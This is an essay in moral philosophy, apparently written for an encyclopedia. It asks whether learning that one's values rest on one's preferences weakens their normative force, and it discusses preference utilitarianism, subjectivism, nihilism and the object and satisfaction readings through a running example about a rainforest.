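# Value based on preferences: does knowing that your values rest on what you want weaken their claim on you?

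## What it means for value to rest on preferences

Some theories in moral philosophy hold that things are valuable because people want them. Suppose Ana wants a rainforest to survive. She has no plans to visit it, and she would want it to survive even if it did nothing for the climate or for anyone's income. Then, after reading some philosophy, she comes to believe that the forest's survival is valuable only because people want it. The forest has not changed, and for now she still wants it to survive. But she used to think that the forest had a claim on her, and that claim may now seem to be only her own wish. A value has normative force when it gives a person reason to act or care, beyond the fact that she happens to care already. The undermining worry is that a person's values lose this force when she learns that they rest on her preferences.

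The rainforest example comes from *Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg, 1996), a debate between two philosophers about preference utilitarianism, the view that acts are right when they do best by everyone's preferences taken together. They disagreed over whether value lies in the satisfaction of the wish (the satisfaction reading) or in the forest itself (the object reading). A preference here is a state of wanting or favouring one thing over another, and the term also covers desires.

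### Wanting something for its own sake

Ana's preference is intrinsic because she wants the forest to survive for its own sake. A farmer downstream may want it to survive because the trees hold the soil and keep his river clear. His preference is instrumental, so if a settling pond kept the river clearer, he would no longer need the trees.

Philosophers also speak of intrinsic value, and they have used the phrase for two different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) mentions in one sentence both the value a thing has "in itself" and the value it has "for its own sake". Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) separates the question of whether a person values a thing as an end or as a means from the question of whether its goodness comes from its own nature or from an outside source. On this view, a thing could be good as an end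 even if its goodness comes from the interest people take in it.

Ana now believes just this about the forest. Even if the forest's value comes from her wanting it, it doesn't follow that the forest is a mere means to her getting what she wants, or that she cared about her own satisfaction all along. Someone who confuses the two distinctions will draw that conclusion. Korsgaard traced the same mistake in talk about pleasure, where people pass from "this is good because it is pleasant" to "this is only a means to pleasure".

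Ana used to think that she wanted the forest to survive because its survival was good, but now she thinks that its survival is good because she and others want it. People who hold these opposite views could agree about which things are good and still disagree about why. David Sobel defends the second view for well-being and for reasons to act. In a review of Sobel's *From Valuing to Value*, Bramble explains that Sobel takes people's wants to make it true that they have the reasons they do, not merely to match those reasons perfectly.

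Bramble doubts that preferences come first in the explanation even when people choose ice cream. One person has reason to choose chocolate and another to choose vanilla, and the obvious explanation is that they like different flavours. But the reason to choose chocolate may be the pleasure it gives, and people may want pleasure because it is so plainly valuable. If it is open to dispute whether preferences explain value or value explains preferences in this case, we shouldn't expect the answer to be obvious for rainforests.

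### Causing, constituting and justifying

Ana might sum up her new belief by saying that her values rest on her preferences. This sentence is ambiguous, and the undermining worry arises on only one reading of it.

Ana might mean that her preferences caused her judgement. Perhaps she grew up near woods, liked them, and only later came to think that forests matter. Someone who thinks the forest is valuable whatever anyone wants can accept all of this, just as a girl who takes up mathematics to please a teacher still learns real theorems. But if upbringing or evolution would have given Ana her judgement whether or not it was true, she has less reason to trust it. Sobel himself argues this way when he suggests that evolution or society may have trained people to think that even a thoroughly callous person has reason to be decent. Such arguments raise doubt about whether a judgement is correct,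 whereas if preferences make the forest valuable, Ana's judgement about it is correct, given what people want.

On the constitution view, the forest's survival is valuable because people want it. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2003), in *Subjectivism and Objectivism*, explains this with a chess example from Rabinowicz. A white rook on a1 can take a black queen on a7 when no piece stands in the way, but the position makes the move permissible only because there are conventions about how rooks move. Likewise, features of the forest such as its age and the number of species in it make its survival good, but only because of people's preferences. Rønnow-Rasmussen contrasts this view, on which there is no value until somebody wants something, with a "spotlight" view, on which wanting a thing only reveals value that was already there.

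Garcia and Green Werkmäster (2018) argue in *Subjectivism and the Framework of Constitutive Grounds* that the background preferences turn facts into reasons. The fact that the forest holds thousands of species is a reason to favour its survival because people favour the forest partly for its species.

Or Ana might mean that her preference is the justification she would offer. She would say that she gives money to a conservation fund because she wants the forest to survive, and give no other reason. Hardly anyone defends a donation that way, and the constitution view does not require it. Similarly, a chess player explains a move by describing the position on the board, not by citing the rules. A preference can belong in the justification when it is one of the features that make something good, as when a host serves fish because her guests prefer it. Ana's preference is not one of the features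 that make the forest good.

The undermining worry concerns the claim about constitution. People confuse that claim with the other two partly because someone who says "I value it because I want it" may be reporting a history, a ground or an argument. A better reason for the confusion is that if the species make the forest's survival good, and preferences make the species count, then preferences indirectly make the forest's survival good. Garcia and Green Werkmäster grant this, but reply that what makes a thing valuable is what we would first point to if someone asked. That seems right as a description of how people talk. It will not do much for a person who keeps asking why, because she finds her own preference at the end of every chain of answers and can easily mistake it for the justification she had been relying on.

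### Subjectivism is not nihilism

Subjectivism is the view that a person's attitudes make things valuable for her, or make facts into reasons for her. Objectivism is the view that at least some things are valuable regardless of anyone's attitudes. Writers have also used "subjectivism" for other positions, such as that "good" means "liked by me", or that satisfied preferences are the only good things. Neither follows from the definition above.

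Rønnow-Rasmussen stresses that a subjectivist and an objectivist can make all the same evaluations. Both can hold that the forest's survival is good for its own sake and that its loss would be terrible, and both can send money. A subjectivist can also hold that the forest stays valuable when nobody is thinking about it. On one option Rønnow-Rasmussen describes, once someone has taken up the attitude, the thing stays valuable until she changes her mind. Many subjectivists also count only idealised preferences, those a person would have if she were better informed or more coherent.

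Nihilism is a different view altogether. Kahane, in *If Nothing Matters*, takes it to combine two denials: nothing is good or bad, and there are no reasons to do, want or feel anything. He sets out one route to it in two premises:

1. Nothing matters objectively.
2. For something to matter just is for it to matter objectively.

It follows that nothing matters. A thoroughgoing subjectivist accepts premise 1 but rejects premise 2, since she thinks things can matter by mattering to someone. Many objectivists accept premise 2 but reject premise 1. The nihilist needs both. So if Ana goes from "the forest's survival is valuable because people want it" to "then it isn't really valuable", she has added premise 2, perhaps without noticing. She may be right to add it, and Kahane thinks philosophers have defended each premise well enough to make nihilism a live possibility. But premise 2 needs its own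 argument, which subjectivism can't supply because a subjectivist must reject that premise.

### What a preference depends on

Whether the new belief disturbs Ana's wish turns partly on what the wish depended on in the first place.

Some preferences are conditional on their own persistence. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives the example of wanting to swim when the Moon rises. He may want this only on the condition that he still wants to swim then. Parfit thought that many of the desires we expect to enjoy fulfilling are like this, because once the desire has gone, we would get no satisfaction from fulfilling it and feel no distress if it went unfulfilled.

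Many preferences are not conditional on the person continuing to have them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him her life's ambitions. By the end of the journey, he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire won't last. Still, he wants her to succeed whether or not he goes on caring about it. A preference can even conflict with a later one. Rønnow-Rasmussen gives the example of a person who now wants others not to do everything possible to keep her alive when she is old, although she has good evidence that most old people want to go on living.

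A preference can also be conditional on its object having independent value, meaning value whether or not anyone wants it. Suppose a man keeps a yearly fast because he believes fasting has independent value. A friend persuades him that it is valuable only because people want it, so he breaks his fast. His desire to fast had not faded beforehand. He wanted to fast only if fasting had independent value, and he now thinks it doesn't. Parfit discusses a related class of desires, those that depend on value judgements or ideals, and finds it plausible that a person who has given up the judgement can usually ignore the desire that went with it. Kahane describes a similar case, in which a bird-watcher suddenly finds bird-watching completely pointless and so stops caring about it. But the bird-watcher has concluded that his hobby has no value of any kind, which goes further than subjectivism does.

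A categorical preference does not depend on its own continued existence or on a belief that its object has independent value. The wish for the stranger's success is a good everyday candidate, because it is hard to imagine someone giving it up after hearing that the stranger's success has no value apart from what she and other people want.

Ana can therefore ask herself two questions about the forest. The first is whether she wants it to survive even in a future in which nobody, including her, cares about forests any more. Rabinowicz, in the debate with Österberg, had in mind people who would answer yes. The second is whether she wants it to survive even if all value comes from wanting. Answering yes to one does not settle the other, and she may never have considered either. If she answers yes to both, her preference is categorical, and it does not depend on anything that subjectivism denies.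 If she answers no to the second, accepting subjectivism removes the condition on which she wanted the forest to survive. If she is consistent, she will then stop wanting it to survive, and her preference will no longer contribute to the forest's value.

### Whether the knowledge should weaken values, and whether it does

We can ask whether Ana's knowledge that her values rest on her preferences *should* weaken those values, and separately whether it *does*, in her or in people like her. J. L. Mackie, a philosopher who denied that there are objective values, answered the two questions differently in a passage that Kahane quotes. He wrote that the absence of objective values is "not a good reason for abandoning subjective concern", but that giving up the belief in them can cause a person's concern to decay, at least for a while.

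Whether knowing that your values rest on what you want should weaken them is a philosophical question. The answer depends on what reasons are, whether Ana would be inconsistent if she went on caring, and what to say about cases like the fast and the stranger on the train. In *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, Hazlett takes up a similar question, whether someone who thinks that nothing matters is irrational to care about anything. He argues that the problem arises because desire is itself a kind of evaluation and can be irrational. Followers of David Hume deny this, and a survey could not settle the disagreement.

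Whether knowing that values rest on preferences does weaken them is a causal question, which psychological theory, surveys, experiments and reports from people who have been through such a change of mind can help answer. Kahane's treatment of nihilism shows that a belief's psychological effects can differ greatly from what it logically requires. He accepts that a person could believe in nihilism and keep all her old concerns without contradicting herself, but he predicts that many of them would fade, because people normally stop caring about what they have come to think worthless. Similarly, even if a sound argument showed that Ana has no reason to give up on the forest, she might still cancel her donation. And if an experiment found that readers of a sceptical essay gave less to charity, that would not show that they were right to.

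For an objectivist, if Ana stops caring about the forest, it is as valuable as it ever was and she is missing something. For a subjectivist, if Ana's wish for the forest to survive fades, part of what made its survival valuable fades too. Unless some other preference, hers or someone else's, still supports the forest's survival, nothing makes it wrong for her to have stopped caring.

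## Arguments that value resting on preferences cannot guide the person who knows it

Suppose the conservation fund asks Ana to double her donation. Before she read any philosophy, she would have asked herself whether the forest was worth it. Now she thinks that its survival is valuable only because she and others want it, so she seems to be asking herself only how much she wants it. Several philosophers have argued that a person in her position lacks something she needs in order to act. Their arguments differ, but together they support a single argument with four premises:

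1. My preferring a thing constitutes its value for me.
2. In caring about the thing, I take it to merit my care whether or not I care.
3. If I accept premise 1, I have to give up the thought that the thing merits my care whether or not I care.
4. Care that has lost its supposed ground has lost its claim on me.

So if I accept premise 1, my care for the thing has no claim on me.

Premises 1 and 3 are about meaning in a broad sense, which includes what it is for a thing to be valuable and what follows from that. Premise 2 is a psychological claim about people who care about things, and it could be true of some and false of others. Premise 4 is about reasons, so watching Ana could not confirm it.

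How worrying premise 1 is depends on whose attitudes value rests on. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, counts a judgement as subjective when its accuracy depends on a point of view. For example, the salt is to the right of the pepper from one side of the dinner table and to the left from the other, and asparagus is tasty to one diner and disgusting to another. But a point of view can also belong to a whole culture, as with a sense of humour, or to human beings in general, if being red is a matter of looking red to typical humans. Premise 1 treats the forest's value like the tastiness of asparagus. Someone could agree that value depends on a point of view but think it is much more like colour, in which case Ana's own wish would have little to do with whether the forest is valuable.

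The words "whether or not I care" are also ambiguous, and the argument works only if they mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3. They could mean that the forest would still merit care if Ana lost interest in it or, more strongly, that her caring plays no part in making it merit care. Most people who love a forest probably believe the first. But on that reading premise 3 is doubtful, because Ana's present wish may cover times when she no longer has it, like Parfit's wish for the stranger on the train. On the stronger reading premise 3 is close to a truism, but premise 2 then requires ordinary people to have a view about where value comes from, and many of them have never formed one.

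The four premises also don't entail that subjectivism is false. To reach that conclusion, we would have to add that Ana's care does have a claim on her, and then infer that premise 1 is false. (Parfit argues more directly that subjectivism is false.) Without the added premise, the argument might show that nobody can live by subjectivism while keeping it in mind, or only that people who come to believe it will regret doing so.

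### Sisyphus and the view from inside

In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill for ever, and the stone always rolls back down. The American philosopher Richard Taylor used the myth in *The Meaning of Life*, an essay in *Good and Evil* (1970), to ask what makes an existence meaningless. He didn't think hard work was the cause. Sisyphus's life would have no more meaning if the stone were a pebble he could carry without effort, and prisoners who dig pointless holes would be no better off if the holes were smaller.

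Taylor then imagined Sisyphus with an irrational but deeply rooted desire to push rocks. According to Oxford University Press's summary of the essay, he concluded that we would have to think of this Sisyphus as happy. Taylor thought it much better to be absorbed in a life with no objective point than bored by one full of meaningful tasks.

David Wiggins objected to this in a lecture, *Truth, Invention, and the Meaning of Life* (1976). He contrasted how a life looks from outside with how it looks to the person living it. From outside, Sisyphus is doing nothing worthwhile and happens to have an appetite for it. But Sisyphus himself has to think that getting the stone up the hill is worth doing, rather than just finding an appetite in himself and obeying it. Wiggins thought that people deciding what to do look for reasons that don't come from their own will, and often could not go on unless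 they believed they had some. So the contented Sisyphus relies on a thought that Taylor, from outside, takes to be false. If Sisyphus found out what the gods had done to him, he would have to look at himself from outside too.

This supports premise 2, that people who care about a thing take it to merit their care. But the example is persuasive partly because the gods put the desire there, and people dislike manipulation. If Sisyphus instead came to love the work unaided, as people come to love long-distance running, that would seem less disturbing, but pushing a stone that will only roll back down would still look like a poor thing to love. Wolf (2010) would see this as a reason to deny that his life is meaningful, since she thinks, in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, that a meaningful life needs loving engagement with projects that are worthy of it. Her objection concerns what Sisyphus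 loves, and a rainforest is not a poor thing to love. A subjectivist still has to explain why the forest is a better object of love than the stone, but Ana can pity Sisyphus without thinking she is in his position.

Wiggins himself thought that value depends partly on what people want. On his view, we can desire a thing because it is good, and it can also be good because we desire it, provided that we explain the two uses of "because" differently. Human desires help make up the point of view from which anyone can see that the thing is good, much as human eyesight makes up the point of view from which a postbox is red. He was attacking theorists who leave a person's confidence in her projects in place while holding, from outside, that nothing supports it. His argument against them is strong, because it would be very hard to deliberate with that confidence while believing that nothing supports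 it. Their position may therefore be unliveable, but that doesn't show that it is false. Nor does the argument count against a theory like Wiggins's own, on which our desires are part of what makes things good. The claim that nothing has value from a sufficiently detached point of view needs a separate argument.

The philosopher Fiona Ellis agrees with Wiggins's criticisms but doubts that one can stop where he did. She argues that an adequate alternative may have to move toward God, which Wiggins would not have welcomed.

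### Desire and the appeal of its object

Suppose a woman smells bread baking and wants some because it seems appealing. She doesn't start with an urge and then look for a reason to act on it. In *The Authority of Affect* (2001), Mark Johnston argued that desire gets its authority from this appearance of appeal, because it lets a person understand from her own point of view why she should want the thing. If she came to think that her desire had produced the appeal, she could no longer cite the appeal in support of the desire, because the desire would be supporting itself.

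Johnston's argument supports premise 2, because a desired thing seems to merit the desire, and premise 4, because desire loses its authority without that appearance. He took the authority to be genuine and concluded that our feelings reveal an appeal that things already have. This is the backwards reasoning that would show subjectivism to be false. It should convince only readers who are more confident in this authority than in any theory that would undermine it.

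The comparison with the rumour also assumes that the appeal comes from the same desire it is meant to support. Dasgupta shows another possibility with the film *The Big Lebowski*, which he finds funny. He writes that if he didn't realise this depends on his point of view, he would suppose that the humour was wholly in the film, as a shape is in a figure. Since he does realise it, he sees the humour as coming from the film, himself and his culture together. He has given up something very like the thought in premise 2, but he still thinks the film is funny, and he describes the change as a gain in accuracy.

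His present amusement doesn't by itself make the film funny, either. People can sensibly say that a joke makes them laugh but isn't funny, and Dasgupta suggests that this may be because cultural norms help determine what is funny. Similarly, a person's lasting tastes, rather than this morning's hunger, could explain why bread appeals to her.

But humour may be too easy a case. Someone can laugh at a film without thinking it has any claim on her, whereas Ana thought the forest did. She may find the forest as appealing as ever and still feel that she has lost what she cared about. For her, Johnston's argument shows that subjectivism is unwelcome, but to show that it is false, he would have to convince her that the forest had a claim on her in the first place.

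### Choosing what is significant

In *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991), the philosopher Charles Taylor argued that people cannot give their lives significance just by choosing for themselves. Nobody can simply decide that the most significant thing in life is wiggling her toes in warm mud, and without further explanation, other people wouldn't understand what she meant. Having exactly 3,732 hairs on one's head isn't significant either, although it might be in a society that held the number sacred. Taylor thought that things are significant only against a background that the individual does not make up, which he called a horizon. He argued that if people could settle by choice which questions were significant, no question would be.

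This is an argument for premise 3. Taylor thinks that a person cannot see something as significant while seeing herself as the source of its significance. This seems right about choice, and it shows that the kind of subjectivism on which a bare decision makes things matter is false. But Ana never decided to want the forest to survive, and she could not stop wanting it by deciding to. So a subjectivist who rests value on preferences can agree with everything Taylor says about the mud.

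Taylor could answer that a want that merely happens to a person is as arbitrary as the number of hairs on her head. That would fairly describe a craving for warm mud if the person could say nothing in favour of the mud. Ana can say a lot in favour of the forest, such as that it is old and that thousands of species live there. She now believes that these features count only because people care about them, but Taylor's sacred number would be significant for the same reason.

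Soccer's offside rule, which Dasgupta discusses for another purpose, also depends on people. The 1866 rules put a player offside if she was closer to the opponents' goal than the third-last opponent, and today's rules use the second-last. Nothing in nature favours either version, and people settled on the present one because they enjoy the game it produces. Yet a striker can't make herself onside by choosing or wanting to be. So a standard can be independent of one person's will and still depend on people's attitudes. Taylor's examples show only that significance has to be independent of the individual's will.

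### Acting in full knowledge of one's motives

Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) contains a test that bears on premise 4. She thought that a theory of morality must explain why people act morally, and that people must be able to know the theory is true of them and still believe they have good reason to act as they do.

Suppose evolution has given human beings a powerful instinct to do whatever preserves the species, and our moral feelings are expressions of this instinct. This theory might explain very well why a woman gives up her life for others. But before she does so, she can ask whether she has good reason to die, and telling her that she has a strong instinct to do it doesn't answer her question. She might reasonably wish to be rid of the instinct.

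A theory could fail this test and still be true. If the evolutionary story is correct, it is correct however people feel on hearing it. What failing the test would show is that people can't both know the theory and act with conviction, at least when acting costs them a great deal. In other words, it would show that the theory is unliveable. (Kahane's argument that people who believed in nihilism would stop caring is about what a belief causes, whereas Korsgaard is asking what a person could justify to herself.)

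It isn't clear that a preference-based theory fails. The instinct in the example serves the preservation of the species, an aim the woman may not share. Ana wants the forest to survive, and her preference serves that aim rather than one she may not share. She can think "this matters because I and other people want it" and see whether she is still willing to sign the cheque. She may well be if it is for fifty dollars. If the fund wanted her house, she might start to ask why this wish should outweigh her wish to go on living there, and telling her how much she wants the forest to survive would not help her much. So the size of the sacrifice may matter more than Korsgaard's example suggests, since someone who gives up very little may never ask for a justification.

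Korsgaard does not think her test favours objectivism. She thinks an objectivist who says that a value exists independently of us has yet to explain why we have to act on it. On her own theory, as Dasgupta summarises it, normative judgements are true because of what it is to be a free agent who can act on reasons. Dasgupta points out that this too would make them depend on a point of view, although one that nobody could escape. So Korsgaard thinks value can depend on us and still pass her test. She would be much less happy with a theory on which value depends on whatever Ana happens to want.

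### Personal values without preference

Objectivists avoid the worry by denying premise 1, but Kirwin (2023) observes in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* that most of them allow that some values come from a person's own wants. Thomas Nagel, who defends objective values elsewhere, wrote that most of the things we pursue acquire value only because of our interest in them, and that one "would have to be dotty" to suppose otherwise about such personal values. If Nagel is right, the worry applies to hobbies, careers and much else in ordinary life even if objectivism is true of justice and cruelty.

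Kirwin thinks that objectivists concede too much here, and that they do so because people like different things. In an example she borrows from Mark Schroeder, Ronnie loves dancing and so has a reason to go to a party, while Bradley hates dancing and has a reason to stay away. If the value of dancing is in the world for anyone to find, it is puzzling that they don't both find it. It seems absurd to say that Bradley is mistaken, so philosophers conclude that dancing must be valuable for Ronnie because he likes it.

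Her alternative is that people have different expertise about value. She imagines four people who walk into a professor's study:

- The janitor sees a banana skin in the wastepaper basket, where he has asked the professor again and again not to put one.
- The professor doesn't notice the banana skin, but sees that someone has disturbed his papers.
- A botanist sees that the plants on the windowsill are rare orchids from Borneo.
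- A detective sees a possible crime scene.

They notice different things, but everything they notice is really there. Kirwin suggests that a love of the blues or classical music works the same way. Each is an ability to perceive a kind of value that other people miss, and a person may have it because of accidents such as the records her parents played or unusually sharp hearing. On this account, growing up near woods may have taught Ana to see what is good about forests, but it did not make them good.

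Kirwin's best evidence is what it feels like to acquire a taste. When she came to like Rothko's paintings, it seemed to her that they had always had a depth she had been unable to see, not just that she had gone from being bored by big red squares to enjoying them. This supports premise 2 better than Sisyphus does, because it is an ordinary experience that involves no tampering by a god. Kirwin considers the suspicion that people may simply be impressed by whatever they like at the moment, and answers it with an example of losing a taste. She enjoyed art-house films in her twenties and now mostly watches reruns of crime dramas, but she thinks the films are as good as ever and that she has lost some of the patience it takes to appreciate them.

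Kirwin also applies the account to love. Harry Frankfurt wrote that his children are valuable and important to him because he loves them. Kirwin replies that parents are especially well placed to see how wonderful their children really are. On her view, a stranger who finds the same children tiresome has missed something real that the parents see.

On Kirwin's view, even ice cream has real value. Peanut-butter-cup and vanilla are good in different ways, and someone who prefers one need not think it is better. A person who dislikes all ice cream misses out on something, as a colour-blind person does, but neither has made a mistake. Some kinds of appreciation may exclude each other. Kirwin suspects that learning to love opera properly would weaken her socialist commitments, though she thinks both have real value.

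Kirwin still accepts that Ronnie and Bradley have different reasons because they have different preferences. But she thinks Ronnie's preference gives him a reason only because it puts him in touch with the value dancing already had. If she is right, Ana can say that she gives to the fund because she loves the forest without implying that her love makes it worth saving.

None of this shows that premise 1 is false. Kirwin says that she offers no independent argument for objective value, and that other theories can also explain the experiences she describes. If her account works, it shows that people can differ in their personal values without those values resting on preference.

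It is also hard to tell expertise from illusion. Kirwin says that a student who sees pink elephants among the professor's plants has no special expertise about them, because they aren't there. Someone else can go over to the plants and look. It is much less clear how anyone would check whether the contented Sisyphus has discovered something good about pushing stones or is under a similar illusion. The strange origin of his desire would not settle the question, since Kirwin allows that real expertise can come from all sorts of accidents. Ana faces a milder form of the same problem. Kirwin's account would restore the forest's claim on her, but her wanting that is no evidence that the account is true.

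### Where a reply could deny the argument

| Premise | What it is about | Kind of reply that denies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. My preferring a thing constitutes its value for me. | Meaning | Objectivism, extended by Kirwin to personal values; or a theory that rests value on everyone's preferences, or on idealised ones |
| 2. In caring about a thing, I take it to merit my care whether or not I care. | Psychology | An account of caring that does not require this thought |
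| 3. If I accept premise 1, I have to give up that thought. | Meaning | An account of merit that is compatible with value resting on preferences |
| 4. Care that has lost its supposed ground has lost its claim on me. | Reasons | A theory of reasons on which care can have a claim without that ground |

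## How preference utilitarians answer

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who later argued that rational moral thinking leads to preference utilitarianism, describes an encounter with a worry related to the undermining one in *Nothing Matters* (1972). A cheerful, sincerely religious Swiss boy of about eighteen came to stay with the Hares, who put their few French books by his bed, including Camus's *L'Étranger*. After about a week, the boy had concluded that nothing matters. He asked for cigarettes, though he had not smoked until then, shut himself in his room with them, and came down to meals without saying a word.

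Hare asked the boy what the word "matters" is for. The boy agreed that people use it to express concern. Concern is always somebody's, so when someone says that a thing matters or doesn't matter, we can ask whose concern he means. The boy was concerned about several things himself, so he could not sincerely say that nothing mattered. He ate a hearty breakfast the next morning. Hare thought the boy had mistaken mattering for something that things do. Westphal (2020) recalls Hare's comparison of "my wife matters" with "my wife chatters". The sentences look alike, but only chattering is an activity. Someone who watches the world for signs of mattering will find none, and a novelist can then easily persuade him that nothing matters.

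Hare thought that when we call a thing important we express our concern and don't describe the thing, so he was not claiming that concern makes things valuable. Still, a preference utilitarian could borrow his reply, which amounts to denying premise 2 of the argument in the last section. If Hare is right, people who care about a thing never thought that it merits their care whether or not they care, because there is no such thought to have. He said that he did not understand what people meant by the objectivity of values. To show that they meant nothing, he imagined one world with objective values and another in which they have been annihilated, while people in both go on caring about the same things. He asked what the difference was, and answered "None whatever".

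Parfit (2006), in *Normativity*, replied that Hare did not understand one use of "matters". Hare never tried to remind his guest that some things, such as suffering, do matter, because on his view nothing can be truly described as mattering. Parfit compared Hare's two worlds with a pair in which mathematicians reach the same answers but arithmetical truths are necessary in only one. We can't find a difference between those worlds because one of them is impossible. Similarly, if intense suffering really is bad, it is bad in every possible world, and if suffering could not be bad, it is bad in none. Either way, one of Hare's two worlds could not exist, so our failure to find a difference between them doesn't show that talk of objective value is empty.

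Parfit seems to me right about this, but his argument doesn't show which of the two worlds is impossible, so it doesn't establish that suffering matters. Kahane adds a possibility unwelcome to both philosophers: Parfit may be right about what people mean by "matters", and Hare may be right that the world contains nothing of the kind. If so, the boy was right that nothing matters, and Hare relieved his distress only by confusing him.

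Hare's treatment suits a person who has stopped noticing that he cares. A boy who chain-smokes because he thinks nothing matters evidently minds that nothing matters, and noticing this may have helped him. But Ana already knows that she cares about the forest. If Hare asked whose concern she was expressing, she would say it was her own, and that this was what troubled her.

### Getting what we want, or the thing we want

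Preference utilitarians can offer Ana more than Hare's question, because they have a theory of what is good. They count everyone's intrinsic preferences, or in some versions only idealised ones. But even if we know whose preferences count, we can still ask what those preferences make good.

Österberg defended the satisfaction reading, on which people getting what they want is good for its own sake. Rabinowicz defended the object reading, on which the forest's survival is good for its own sake. He did so only conditionally, writing in *Värde grundat på preferens* (Rabinowicz, 1996), a shorter Swedish version of the debate, that if preference utilitarianism is reasonable at all, it is more reasonable on the object reading. In practice the two readings are easy to confuse, because people who want the forest to survive get what they want exactly when it survives. But they might have wanted something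 else, and then satisfying them would have had nothing to do with the forest.

The two philosophers traced their disagreement to two pictures of a good utilitarian. In one, she is an impartial spectator who steps back from her own involvement and wishes everybody well. Wishing Ana well doesn't require wanting what Ana wants. Having stepped back, the spectator may even lose her reasons for wanting the things that people want from their particular places in the world. She may then be tempted to conclude that forests, careers and symphonies have no unconditional value, and that value lies in the fulfilment of wants as such. Rabinowicz saw Kant's influence here, although Kant did not take this last step.

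The other picture is of a participant who enters into other people's points of view and takes on their preferences. When she takes on Ana's, she comes to want the forest to survive for its own sake, so its survival looks good to her. Rabinowicz described the ideal here as universalised subjectivity, in contrast to the spectator's objectivity, and traced the picture to Hume, who based morality on sympathy.

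Rabinowicz argued that if we step back far enough, we will see no value. Brännmark (1998), in *Deltagarmodellen för preferensutilitarism*, thought that even if we could still see values from there, they would no longer matter. From the point of view of the universe, he wrote, I have no more reason to promote my own welfare than another person's, but there is also no reason to promote anyone's. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) raised the same problem in a review of the joint paper. If detachment takes away the spectator's reasons to care about what people want, they saw no reason why she should still care that they get it.

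This is a serious objection to the spectator model, but the satisfaction reading doesn't depend on that model. McNaughton and Garrard point out that a benevolent person, however detached, wants people's lives to go well, and that this leaves open what makes a life go well. They suggest a simpler source for the satisfaction reading. Utilitarians have usually held that only welfare is good, and some think that a person fares well when her preferences are satisfied.

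### Butler's problem

Rabinowicz's best argument against the satisfaction reading adapts one that Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, used against hedonism. Butler noticed that without other desires, self-love would have "absolutely nothing to employ itself about". Similarly, if people's only preference were that their preferences be satisfied, they would have no other preferences to satisfy.

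Nobody is in that condition, but Rabinowicz thought the satisfaction reading would require people to come closer to it. On that reading, neither the forest nor anything else people ordinarily want for its own sake has value for its own sake. Yet people must go on wanting these things, or there would be nothing to satisfy. He concluded that the view depends on the same attitudes it rejects. He also found it hard to see what could be good about fulfilling our wishes if everything we wish for is worthless. He allowed that getting what one wants might be one good among many, but could not see how it could be the only one.

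Brännmark turned this into a problem about a single person. Suppose Ana accepts the satisfaction reading. As a moral agent, she believes that only the satisfaction of preferences is good for its own sake, but as a human being she has many intrinsic preferences. Either she lives with a strange split between the two, or she starts to see her ordinary wants as mere means to satisfaction. In the second case, her only intrinsic preference is to satisfy her intrinsic preferences, and it isn't clear how anyone could satisfy that.

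Someone who holds the satisfaction reading can answer part of this. A host can care that his guests get the food they like without liking it himself, and nobody would accuse him of disowning their tastes. He needn't tell them that their dinner is worthless, only that what concerns him is that they enjoy it. So Butler's problem is much less troubling when we think about other people's preferences. It is more troubling when Ana thinks about her own, because she can't treat herself as a guest all the time. If she gave up the forest, took up chess and got everything she wanted from it, she would on this reading have lost nothing. (A theorist could even recommend changing people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.)

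Rabinowicz made a related point with the example of wanting to understand the theory of relativity out of curiosity. If nobody else is affected and I have thought carefully about it, a moral theory should presumably count the goals that move me as good. I am moved by the prospect of understanding relativity, and I may have no interest in the further fact that one of my wishes will have come true. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith likewise observe that desires in general usually stay in the background when people deliberate.

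Another question is why satisfaction is good. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, applies the two readings to what is good for a person. Like Kirwin, he borrows Schroeder's example of Ronnie, who wants to dance. On the object reading, dancing is good for Ronnie because he wants to dance. On the satisfaction reading, the combination of wanting to dance and dancing is good for him. But that combination is supposed to be good for him whether or not he desires that his desires be satisfied. If we explained its value by a second-order desire of that kind, we would need a third desire to explain why satisfying the second was good, and so on without end.

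Van Weelden concludes that only the object reading is a truly subjective theory. On the satisfaction reading, the value of satisfying preferences does not itself rest on preference, so Ana could not undermine it by reflecting that it is only something she wants. But this would be little comfort to her, since the forest would no longer be good for its own sake. On the object reading, the forest is still good for its own sake, so its defenders have to explain how that is possible if the forest is good only because people want it.

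### How preferences can make a forest good in itself

An opponent might complain that the object reading is opportunistic. It seems to let me call something good in itself merely because many people want it, although popularity is not a feature of the thing itself. Rabinowicz replied by distinguishing what constitutes a thing's value from what that value supervenes on. In his usage, value supervenes on the features we would cite to justify calling the thing valuable, and these must be features of the thing itself. Preferences constitute the value, and they can do so from outside the thing. A participant who has taken over other people's wish for the forest can cite the species and the old trees, because those are what those people want it for.

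Rabinowicz first illustrated this with the rules of chess, but his colleague Sven Danielsson pointed out that the comparison fails. If the conventions had been different, a legal move might have been illegal, but Rabinowicz did not want to say that the forest's survival would have been worthless if preferences had been different.

The philosopher Krister Bykvist suggested a better comparison. Suppose my umbrella is one metre long, and people fixed the length of a metre by an outside standard, such as a bar in Paris. In a world where the bar was longer, people would say that my umbrella was less than a metre long. We would still describe the umbrella in that world as one metre long, because by "metre" we mean the actual length of our bar. Saul Kripke called such a term a rigid designator because it picks out the same thing in every possible world, even if people in some of those worlds use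 the word differently.

Rabinowicz thought that "good in itself" works in the same way. His proposal has three steps:

1. Take the intrinsic preferences that people in the actual world have, including their preferences about situations that will never arise.
2. Find the features for which they prefer a thing for its own sake.
3. Count things with those features as good in themselves in every possible world, whatever the people there prefer.

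Suppose that the actual world contains a hundred people. Eighty want the forest to survive for its own sake, and twenty are indifferent. The eighty have also thought about a second world, with the same trees and the same species, in which nobody cares whether the forest survives. They want it to survive there too. (McNaughton and Garrard note that the forest's animals would presumably have preferences of their own about losing it, so we have to leave the animals out.)

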